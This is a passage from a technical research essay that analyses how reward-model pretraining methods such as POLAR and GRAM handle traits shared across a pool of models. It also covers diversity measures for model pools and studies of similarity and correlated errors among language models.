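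It is unclear how much POLAR learns about differences between models in the same family. A reward model that recognised families perfectly and guessed within them would have an average loss of about 0.33. The published scaling law gives 0.37 for the largest of the five small models and, extended to 7 billion weights, about 0.34 for POLAR-7B. The reported loss is therefore no evidence that POLAR learned anything finer than family. It doesn't show that POLAR recognises only families either, since partial success on comparisons both within and between families could give a similar average. Reporting the loss separately for the two kinds of comparison would help to settle this.

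### What experiments on shortcuts show

Image researchers have studied this problem for years under the names "shortcuts" and "feature suppression". In *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), the experimenters stamped each training image with its own watermark, which stayed the same when they cropped or recoloured the image. A standard contrastive method learned to match the watermarks, and its loss quickly fell to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the pictures showed. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes test sets built to make features compete, for example by laying handwritten digits over photographs. According to Tonmoy's summary of that work in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a few bits of an easy feature could stop the network from learning the harder one altogether.

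Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss were better at identifying colour but worse at identifying shape and texture. So a falling loss can accompany worse learning of the harder features, which is a reason to be cautious about POLAR's smooth scaling law. When the researchers made the matches harder to pick out, the networks learned shape and texture better and colour worse.

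They also proved two results about the limit of very many mismatches. First, some networks that reach the lowest possible loss keep a given feature and others discard it, so even perfect training doesn't guarantee that a useful feature is kept. Second, if a feature is always the same in the match and the mismatches, every network that reaches the lowest loss discards it. This is close to the blind spot derived above, except that the feature in that example was at 90% everywhere instead of being completely fixed.

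Tonmoy's study of audio is the most useful for thinking about a pool, because it changes the training data and leaves the method alone. Tonmoy trained a network to match sound clips with captions. Adding a large set of spoken words and read speech raised its accuracy at recognising keywords from 13% to 89% but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried two remedies:

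- 29,428 further clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. Emotion accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains and rain, so the network could match clips to captions without attending to the voice.
- 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions. Emotion accuracy rose to 51%, because the words no longer separated one clip from another.

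In a further test, Tonmoy kept the audio of the first set and rewrote the captions so that emotion distinguished them. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points.

If the lesson carries over to reward models, adding more models that express a value won't teach the reward model about that value as long as it can identify those models by easier clues. Models that differ only in that value should work better, such as copies of one base model fine-tuned to give different moral advice. POLAR already controls for topic by starting all three continuations in an example from the same prefix, so the topic can't reveal which two came from the same model.

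### How far the derivation holds

The derivation assumes perfect training, which real training doesn't reach. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that training with a contrastive loss can stop at points where the network has dropped some features but the loss is almost as low as the true minimum. The proof doesn't apply directly to POLAR, because it covers networks that compress each image into a fixed list of numbers, while POLAR reads the reference and candidate together. But in the table of leads, learning the 95%-versus-85% trait lowers the loss about 1/600 as much as learning the 90%-versus-10% trait. This suggests a similar problem, in which a real reward model may never learn small differences between models.

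Imperfect training could also make the blind spots less complete. Two texts by one model tend to be similar, so the network may learn a general measure of similarity and apply it to shared traits too. Agreeing with the reference about the doctor would then raise the score. The loss does little to prevent this, since wrongly favoring agreement by 0.5 on a trait that every model shows 90% of the time would raise the average loss by only about 0.006. POLAR-1.8B without human rankings predicted preferences about as well as a plain text-similarity score, which is consistent with this possibility. Human references might therefore correct shared biases better than the derivation implies.

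The assumption of a large pool matters less. In a finite pool, the mismatched candidate can't come from the model that wrote the reference. Correcting for this widens the gap between two candidates but doesn't change which is more likely to be the match, and in a pool of 184 the correction is tiny for a trait that many models show. The more serious concern is that when many models in the pool are closely related, one family dominates the pool average, as InternLM does in POLAR's pool.

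POLAR's starting weights can already contain biases, and pretraining does little to remove biases toward traits that don't affect its loss. If a finished reward model favours a bias that the whole pool shares, the starting weights or the human rankings are more likely causes than the pretraining loss.

Fine-tuning on human rankings can restore what pretraining missed, as the 7,442 acted clips did for emotion. But people can correct a bias only when the answers they rank differ on it. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of showing a trait, the second- and third-ranked answers would differ on it in about 27,000 of POLAR's 150,000 fine-tuning examples. At 99.9%, they would differ in about 300, and at 100% in none. The most widely shared biases are therefore the hardest to correct at this stage, even if every annotator dislikes them.

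### GRAM: learning to write the answers

GRAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, treats shared traits very differently. In its first stage, a language model receives a prompt x and learns to write two answers to it, yₐ and y_b, one after the other. The loss is

loss = −log π(yₐ, y_b | x),

which is lowest when the model writes each pair as often as it occurs in the data. If 90% of the answers recommend a doctor, the model learns to recommend one 90% of the time. POLAR's score divides by the pool average, which cancels shared traits. GRAM has no such division, so the commonest traits gain the most probability.

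The second stage uses preference labels. The model reads a prompt with two answers and learns to output "A" or "B" for the better one. Wang and colleagues train it to leave 10% of the probability on the other letter (label smoothing) so that it doesn't become overconfident. To score a single answer, GRAM compares it with another answer to the same prompt and uses the probability of preferring it, averaged over both orders of the two answers. In reinforcement learning, the other answer is the one the policy gives when it always picks its most likely next token. GRAM therefore rewards a policy for giving a better answer than its usual one, whereas POLAR rewards it for resembling an answer from another source.

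Wang and colleagues trained GRAM from two Llama chat models on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset, ignoring the labels in the first stage. This is a tiny amount of data compared with POLAR's pretraining data. They compared GRAM with reward models trained on the same labels without the first stage. The results below are for the larger version, which has 8 billion weights. The harmlessness scores come from HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

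| Reward model | RewardBench | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs a score | 74.1% | 75.3% |
| Outputs "A" or "B" | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| GRAM | 85.1% | 83.9% |

Removing the first stage lowered GRAM's RewardBench score by 3.9 points, so most of its lead over the second model comes from learning to write answers. GRAM gained in harmlessness, but POLAR's pretraining had no measurable effect there. One explanation, consistent with the derivation, is that chat models tend to agree about declining harmful requests, and GRAM's loss can pick up what they agree on while POLAR's can't. But GRAM also trained on answers to users, whereas POLAR trained almost entirely on document continuations, which could explain the result equally well.

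It is also unclear how far a model that learns to write something comes to prefer it. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GRAM without the second stage, adding a short cue to make it choose between answers, and report that it performed about as well as full GRAM. This suggests that learning to write and learning to judge are closely linked. However, this version started from a Llama chat model that could probably already compare answers when asked, so the first stage may not explain the result.

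Another of their experiments comes close to varying the pool. They pretrained GRAM on three different sets of 100,000 unlabelled pairs, then fine-tuned each version on the same 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries:

| Pretraining data | Accuracy on summaries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5% |
| General answers, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General answers, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

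The choice of unlabelled text changed the finished reward model's accuracy by 7.3 points, even after identical fine-tuning. However, the texts differed in the kind of task, not in which models wrote the answers, and accuracy on summaries is weak evidence about values.

### GRAM-R²: learning from its own verdicts

The successor to GRAM, *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), has the reward model write out its reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers first trained a helper model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, using 40,500 comparisons that people had explained in writing. The helper then wrote justifications for the existing labels on a million pairs of answers, and the reward model, a Llama chat model, learned from the results.

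The reward model then went through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it labelled 750,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange data, the researchers kept the 500,000 labels it was most confident about, and the helper wrote reasons for them. The reward model then trained on its own verdicts. With 8 billion weights, it scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences, and 81.0% on JudgeBench. A verdict-writing model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2% and 76.9%.

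This self-training procedure could strengthen a bias. If the reward model already favours long answers, it labels them as better, and the confidence filter keeps the cases where that preference is strongest. The helper then supplies reasons for those labels. POLAR's loss leaves the reward model indifferent to a bias the pool shares, and GRAM's first stage makes the model more likely to reproduce that bias in its writing. Self-training can turn the bias into an explicit preference, backed by reasons. Wang, Mu and colleagues filter out unreliable labels and malformed reasons, but a biased label would pass both checks if it were confident and well argued. They didn't measure whether any bias grew between rounds.

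Several models served as the helper, each writing reasons for the same 100,000 labelled pairs. A Llama reward model trained on those reasons scored 69.3% on RM-Bench when the helper was Qwen3-8B and 72.6% when it was Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from the reward model's own family. With larger Qwen helpers, it scored up to 74.8%. Because the labels were the same throughout, these results show that the choice of helper affected the score. The shared family may have helped Llama-3.1-8B, but one comparison can't establish that, and the test measured only accuracy.

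## How can one measure what a pool of models covers?

POLAR's pretraining teaches a reward model about a trait only if the models in the pool differ on it, so anyone choosing a pool needs a way to measure those differences. The number of models is a poor measure of them. Adding fifty copies of Qwen2.5-7B to POLAR's pool would raise the count from 184 to 234 without adding any new kind of answer. It would also make training slightly worse, since some comparisons would train the reward model to distinguish a model from its own copy.

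Several of the better measures come from ecologists, who have the same problem when they compare forests. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that Stirling proposed in 2007, which splits diversity into variety (how many groups there are), balance (how even their shares are) and disparity (how different the groups are from one another). Counting models measures variety at best, and only if each model should count as its own group.

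### The effective number of families

The effective number of groups is the number of equally common groups that would be as diverse as the real, uneven ones. If pᵢ is the share of group i, the two usual versions are

D₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ² and D₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

D₁ is the exponential of the entropy. D₂ is easy to interpret, because 1/D₂ is the chance that two random draws come from the same group. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe the general form, known as the Hill numbers:

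D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

A larger q gives more weight to common groups. At q = 0 the formula counts the groups, and as q grows it approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

The 53 base models in POLAR's pool fall into seven families of 22, 10, 9, 6, 2, 2 and 2. The squares of these counts add up to 713, so D₂ = 53²/713, or about 3.9 equally common families. Adding the 78 InternLM checkpoints gives 131 policies, 67% of them InternLM. The table leaves out the chat models, which produced only about 1% of the text. Dou and colleagues list the models but don't report these calculations or how often they drew each policy, so the figures assume that every policy was equally likely to be drawn.

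| Measure | 53 base models | With 78 checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Families (q = 0) | 7 | 7 |
| Exponential of entropy (q = 1) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Inverse sum of squares (q = 2) | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 / largest share (q = ∞) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Comparisons within one family | 24% | 48% |

The checkpoints more than doubled the number of models but nearly halved the effective number of families. The value of 2.1 here comes from one dominant family, a much smaller second one (Qwen, at 17%) and five others that share the remaining 16%, rather than from two equal families. The effective number alone doesn't show this difference, so it's worth reporting the largest share alongside it.

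The result also depends on the grouping. If values vary more by the developer's country than by model family, the relevant groups are the 123 policies from Chinese developers and the 8 from American ones, and D₂ falls to 1.1. The formula doesn't determine which grouping is right, and it treats any two groups as equally different.

The checkpoints are not copies of one another either. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that checkpoints from one run differed in how often they solved a problem within a given number of attempts. Some later checkpoints scored worse on coverage of the correct answers, even though their average fit to the data was still improving. POLAR's checkpoints probably differ in competence too, with early ones making more errors and becoming incoherent more often. Learning to spot those differences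 could help a reward model judge quality. But the checkpoints come from one developer and one training run, so there is less reason to expect them to disagree about, for example, when a blunt answer is better than a kind one. The figure of 2.1 therefore probably understates the pool's variety in skill more than its variety in values.

### Measures that use similarity

Rao's quadratic entropy drops the assumption that all groups are equally different. It needs a number dᵢⱼ for the difference between groups i and j, and takes the average difference between two random draws:

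Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ.

If d is 0 within a family and 1 between families, Q equals 1 − 1/D₂, which is 0.75 for POLAR's base models and 0.51 with the checkpoints. More realistic values of d would have to come from the models' outputs. Researchers usually turn each text into a vector with an embedding model and compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. With d = 1 − cosine similarity and K texts, the mean pairwise similarity is 1 − Q · K/(K − 1), so it contains the same information as Q.

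One advantage of Q is that it splits into two parts when every model contributes equally many answers:

Q(total) = Q(within models) + Q(between models).

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 50 answers from each of 15 commercial models to twelve prompts asking for a metaphor. Averaging their figures over the prompts gives a total of 0.34, of which 0.19 is within models and 0.15 is between them.

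For POLAR, the between-model part is the one that matters. Take a single trait, and set d to 1 when two answers differ on it and to 0 when they agree. The between-model part is then exactly 2v, where v is the variance between models that determines how strongly POLAR's ideal score responds to the trait. Compare two pools:

| Pool | Total | Within models | Between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
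| Half the models show the trait 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Every model shows it 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The measured diversity of the pooled answers would be the same for both, but POLAR's pretraining could learn the trait only from the top one. GRAM's first stage would learn to show the trait half the time from either.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that mean similarity and Q barely change as a fairly diverse collection becomes more diverse. With n equally common, unrelated groups, Q is 1 − 1/n. Going from two groups to four raises Q from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94.

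The Vendi Score gives an effective number instead, and needs no groups. For n texts, put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n matrix, divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi Score of n texts is n if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Two texts with a similarity of 0.7 give eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, so they count as about 1.5 texts. If models had a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 across families, the Vendi Score of POLAR's 131 policies would be the 3.0 in the table above.

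The Vendi Score can underweight rare classes. In an example from Pasarkar and Dieng, it stays close to 3 for a collection with four classes because one class is rare. They recommend versions with q between 0.1 and 0.5, which respond more to rare items. That recommendation seems right for minority values too. The score also ignores quality, so a pool of models writing nonsense could score very high. Friedman and Dieng advise using it together with a measure of quality.

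Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity one at a time. On Wikipedia sentences, mean pairwise distance ordered the sets only about half as well as it had on simulated data, and they recommend against using it. Graph Entropy, computed from a network of the texts, had the highest average correlation with the true order, at 0.88, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. Every measure that responded strongly to one component also responded to another, and disparity was the hardest to detect. The difficulty of detecting disparity is a problem for studying values, because whether Qwen and Llama differ in what they favour is a question about disparity. The rankings also changed somewhat with the embedding model, and single Wikipedia sentences are very different from chatbot answers.

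### Similarity scores need a baseline

An average cosine similarity of 0.8 between two models' answers to the same prompts means little without a null, a baseline for the similarity to expect if nothing unusual were going on. Schaeffer and colleagues, who dispute the evidence that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", show how much the choice of null matters. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and 0.8 looks extraordinary against that baseline. But answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

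Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 can therefore come from a shared topic, language, rough length and chatbot tone. The different-ideas baseline is fairer, but it still consists of model answers, so any style that all the models share may raise it too.

Human answers would be a better baseline for testing whether a pool of models gives a narrower range of answers than people do, because people also give the same answers as each other. Many would complete "as busy as a" in the same way, for example. This baseline is now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

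To test whether the models in a pool differ from one another at all, one can use a different null, which shuffles the model names among the answers and recalculates the between-model part of Q. With 50 answers per model, chance alone would produce less than 0.01 in the metaphor data, so the observed 0.15 is a real difference between models, though it could be a difference in length or formatting.

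More varied wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas, let alone more varied values. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, an embedding-based measure of the number of directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. However, many more of the poetic answers fitted no clear idea, so the count may have missed some ideas.

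Embeddings measure variety of values even less directly. Ten answers about a colleague who pads their expenses could use ten different metaphors and all recommend reporting the colleague. Two other answers could be worded almost identically but give opposite advice, "report it" and "don't report it". An embedding model would probably rate the ten as more diverse than the two, although only the two disagree about what to do. Measuring variety of values requires labeling the values or using an embedding shown to respond to them.

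### Precision and recall

The measures so far compare a pool only with itself, so a pool could do well on all of them and still omit answers that people would give. Precision and recall compare it with a reference, such as human writing. Let P be the distribution of human texts and Q the distribution of generated ones (not Rao's Q). Then

Precision = the share of Q that falls where P has any probability,

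Recall = the share of P that falls where Q has any probability.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) adapted these measures from image generation. In one of its illustrations, the reference texts are news articles about the world and sport. A generator that writes only world news would ideally have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. One that spreads its articles evenly over world, sport, business and technology would ideally have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. MAUVE, a popular single-number measure, gave the two generators almost the same score.

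To estimate recall, they embedded 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts and drew a ball around each generated text, extending to its fourth-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of human texts inside at least one ball. They found that tuning models for chat raised precision and lowered recall. Since base models and checkpoints generated nearly all of POLAR's pretraining text, its pool may cover more human writing than a pool of chat models would.

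Outliers can distort the estimate, because a text with distant neighbours gets a very large ball. Using more neighbours also pushes both measures towards 1. Recall ignores frequency, which is a bigger problem for reward pretraining. A kind of answer that one model out of 184 writes once in ten thousand attempts counts as fully covered, although the reward model might hardly ever train on it.

### The coverage coefficient

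Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything new, has a measure that does take frequency into account. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give the version for language models. If μ is the distribution that produced the data and π is the policy the developer wants, the coverage coefficient is

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y.

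Suppose people give a certain kind of answer 5% of the time and the pool gives it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 50, so one would need to sample about 50 answers from the pool to have the same 5% chance of seeing that kind of answer as with a single human answer.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the amount of data sufficient to learn a near-best policy grows in proportion to a coefficient of this type. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that produced the data. Song and colleagues add that the coverage required depends on the method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, needs data that cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty needs data that cover only policies close to the starting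 one, though the coefficient can still be very large.

The coefficient is hard to use as it stands. It depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that it cannot be computed exactly from data. It is also a worst case, so one strange answer can determine the result. For POLAR's pool, the coefficient against human writing is almost certainly infinite, because the sampling cutoffs gave zero probability to any text containing a sufficiently unlikely word, and most human texts contain one unless they are very short. It makes more sense to apply the ratio to kinds of answer than to exact texts.

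Chen and colleagues define a less extreme measure, the coverage profile, which is the share of answers from π for which the ratio is at least N. In the example above, the profile is 5% at N = 10 and zero at N = 100. They define it for a single model, but the formula works for a pool's average distribution too. The profile also can't be estimated in general, because the probability that people would write a given text is unknown.

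A further version applies to reward models directly. It comes from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates it. Let e be a reward model's error in the difference between two answers' rewards. The coefficient is the largest value, over all the reward models that training could produce, of

(average e when comparing the desired policy with a baseline) / √(average e² on the training pairs),

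or zero if that is negative. A large value means that a reward model can look accurate on its training pairs and still be badly wrong about the comparisons that matter. If every answer in the training pairs recommends seeing a doctor, a reward model that wrongly penalises leaving this out makes no error on them. The denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. This is the blind spot from POLAR's pretraining in another form.

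### Value coverage

The most direct measure for this purpose is value coverage, the share of candidate sets that contain at least one answer expressing a given value. A candidate set is the group of answers that an annotator compares. If each of k answers independently expresses the value with probability p, the coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, that is about 10% for pairs and 14% for sets of three. Researchers have measured value coverage for 21 language models.

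How developers assemble the sets can matter as much as which models are in the pool. Suppose a tenth of the models always put a user's independence ahead of caution and the rest never do. If one model writes all three answers in a set, value coverage is 10%. If three models drawn at random write one each, it is 27%. The pool, its effective number of families, and its Vendi Score are the same in both cases. When one model writes the whole set, annotators never see the two attitudes side by side, so their rankings can't show which they prefer.

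For the same reason, high coverage isn't enough on its own. If 90% of answers express a value, 99.9% of sets of three answers include at least one that expresses it, but in 73% of sets all three do. So developers should also measure the share of sets that include at least one answer without the value, which is 27% here.

Someone still has to decide which values an answer expresses, and a language model used for the labelling may miss the same values as the pool. Value coverage also doesn't measure how good the answers are. If only the pool's weakest models express a value, that value counts as covered, but annotators may reject those answers for being badly written.

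## How alike are today's language models?

Chat models from different developers often give similar answers to open-ended questions and make the same mistakes on exams. Researchers disagree about how similar the models are, mainly because they use different baselines. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat models, but base models and checkpoints generated about 99% of POLAR's pretraining text. The findings therefore matter more for POLAR's references than for its pool.

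### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real user queries that have many possible good answers, and tested more than 70 models on a selection of them. Three findings drew the most attention:

- Repetition within a model: in 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.
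- Similarity between models: for each prompt, they took 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about 8 different models.
- Shared ideas: when they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, the answers formed "just two primary clusters", time as a river and time as a weaver.

They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to make answers more varied, but 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that the remedy had to come from training.

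Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this evidence in September 2026. They used metaphors they had collected from 15 newer models on 12 topics, and answers Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

The two clusters did not hold up. They had appeared on a flat chart, and in the new data two dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. Three clustering methods that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 groups per topic. A language model then labelled what each answer compared time to:

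| Time as | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | below 4.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. Most of the variety in that column comes from five models that tend to offer several options. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. The original description was wrong, but the corrected one shows even more concentration on a single idea. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics, so it is an extreme case.

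The 0.8 threshold is weak evidence too, since 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas pass it, but the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues found is still 1.9 to 3.1 times as high. The count of 8 models is harder to interpret, because 50 answers would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable, and could all come from one if each model had its own distinct answers. Nobody has measured where human writers would fall. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may partly reflect a common human habit.

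The conclusion about training was the weakest part of the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the min-p developers' own human evaluations show no gain in diversity, so the method's failure here is little evidence about other remedies. Rewording the prompt did help, and the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear idea. The effect of rewording on answer quality wasn't tested.

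Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. The new version softens the disputed claims, for example by calling the weaver cluster secondary, but its main text doesn't mention the critique. They don't appear to have published a separate reply.

In pretraining like POLAR's, the habit of offering several metaphors to choose from would help identify five of the fifteen newer models, but the river metaphor would be much less useful.

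### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scores match human opinion. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six leading reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and scores based on the probability that 56 language models assigned to each answer.

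All three kinds of score correlated substantially less with human ratings when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well. Reinforcement learning would then push a policy towards one of these answers, and the others would disappear even though people liked them just as much.

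The worry is reasonable, but the drop in correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations fall whenever one of the two quantities varies less. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings overall. In a subset where the human ratings vary half as much, the standard correction for restricted range gives 0.28, even though the reward model is no worse there. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect, because an answer that some people rate 1 and others rate 5 gets an average near the middle. The main analysis doesn't correct for this. A more direct test would measure how widely a reward model's scores vary among answers that people rate as equal.

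### Shared mistakes

Exams make it easier to measure similarity, since the questions have known right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
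| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where having the same base architecture added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developer and architecture.

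Models from different companies may not be independent of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A developer who counted them as two families would overestimate how varied a pool containing both was.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed chance agreement with a formula that covers all the answers, right and wrong:

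κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. The expected agreement describes two independent models that put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For questions with k options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

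Suppose two models each assign 80% probability to the correct answer on four-option questions. Independent models would agree 65.3% of the time. If these two agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. κ is zero when models agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

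They also found that language models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges after controlling for accuracy. Using a judge from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

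### When the questions cause the agreement

Both methods assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly, but real exam questions often have one tempting wrong option. Suppose that option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and two others attract 15% each. When two independent models are both wrong, they would then agree 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for this using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They also treated every answer option as a separate item to allow for tempting wrong options. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

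This doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the question just looks hard. A second experiment showed the problem. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other developers, which showed which questions were hard only for OpenAI's. On the Hugging Face data, a more detailed version of the analysis found two clusters of models that seemed to reflect their origins, such as family or contributor, more than skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared structure is real in that data, but that the Helm data is inconclusive.

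The source of the agreement hardly matters for POLAR's pretraining, because any mistake that every model in the pool makes equally often is a blind spot. Difficulty matters more when deciding how to fix the problem, since adding other models will help only if some of them avoid the mistake.

Correlations between forecasting errors need even more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts don't. If two forecasters' guesses varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The reported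 figures are therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

### Where post-training loses variety

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers less varied than instruction tuning alone did. Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it.

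Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that the answer depends on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and its models from each stage. Three versions start from the same base model with 7 billion weights:

- Think learned from 2.3 million worked examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, before DPO and reinforcement learning.
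- Instruct started from Think's instruction-tuned model. It then learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

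| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The largest single loss of variety came from imitating two models. Instruct began with that loss, regained some variety through training on broader data, then lost much of it again in DPO. No single stage is always responsible, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relies largely on rewards that a program can check, so the RL-Zero result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless in general. A reward model that favours familiar answers could have a very different effect.

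Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a test of basic Python programming and 83% on a test of following instructions. Most of the loss on the second test was therefore a loss of variety among correct answers.

In the Think version, diversity fell most on tasks about values, by 78% on PRISM, which covers contested topics, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. These figures measure similarity of meaning in an embedding. But Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another fairly often, and more often than Instruct's did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence.

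The study covers one small model family. It also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, though the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This probably made the base model look less varied than it is, so the true losses of variety may be larger.

### Why typical answers win

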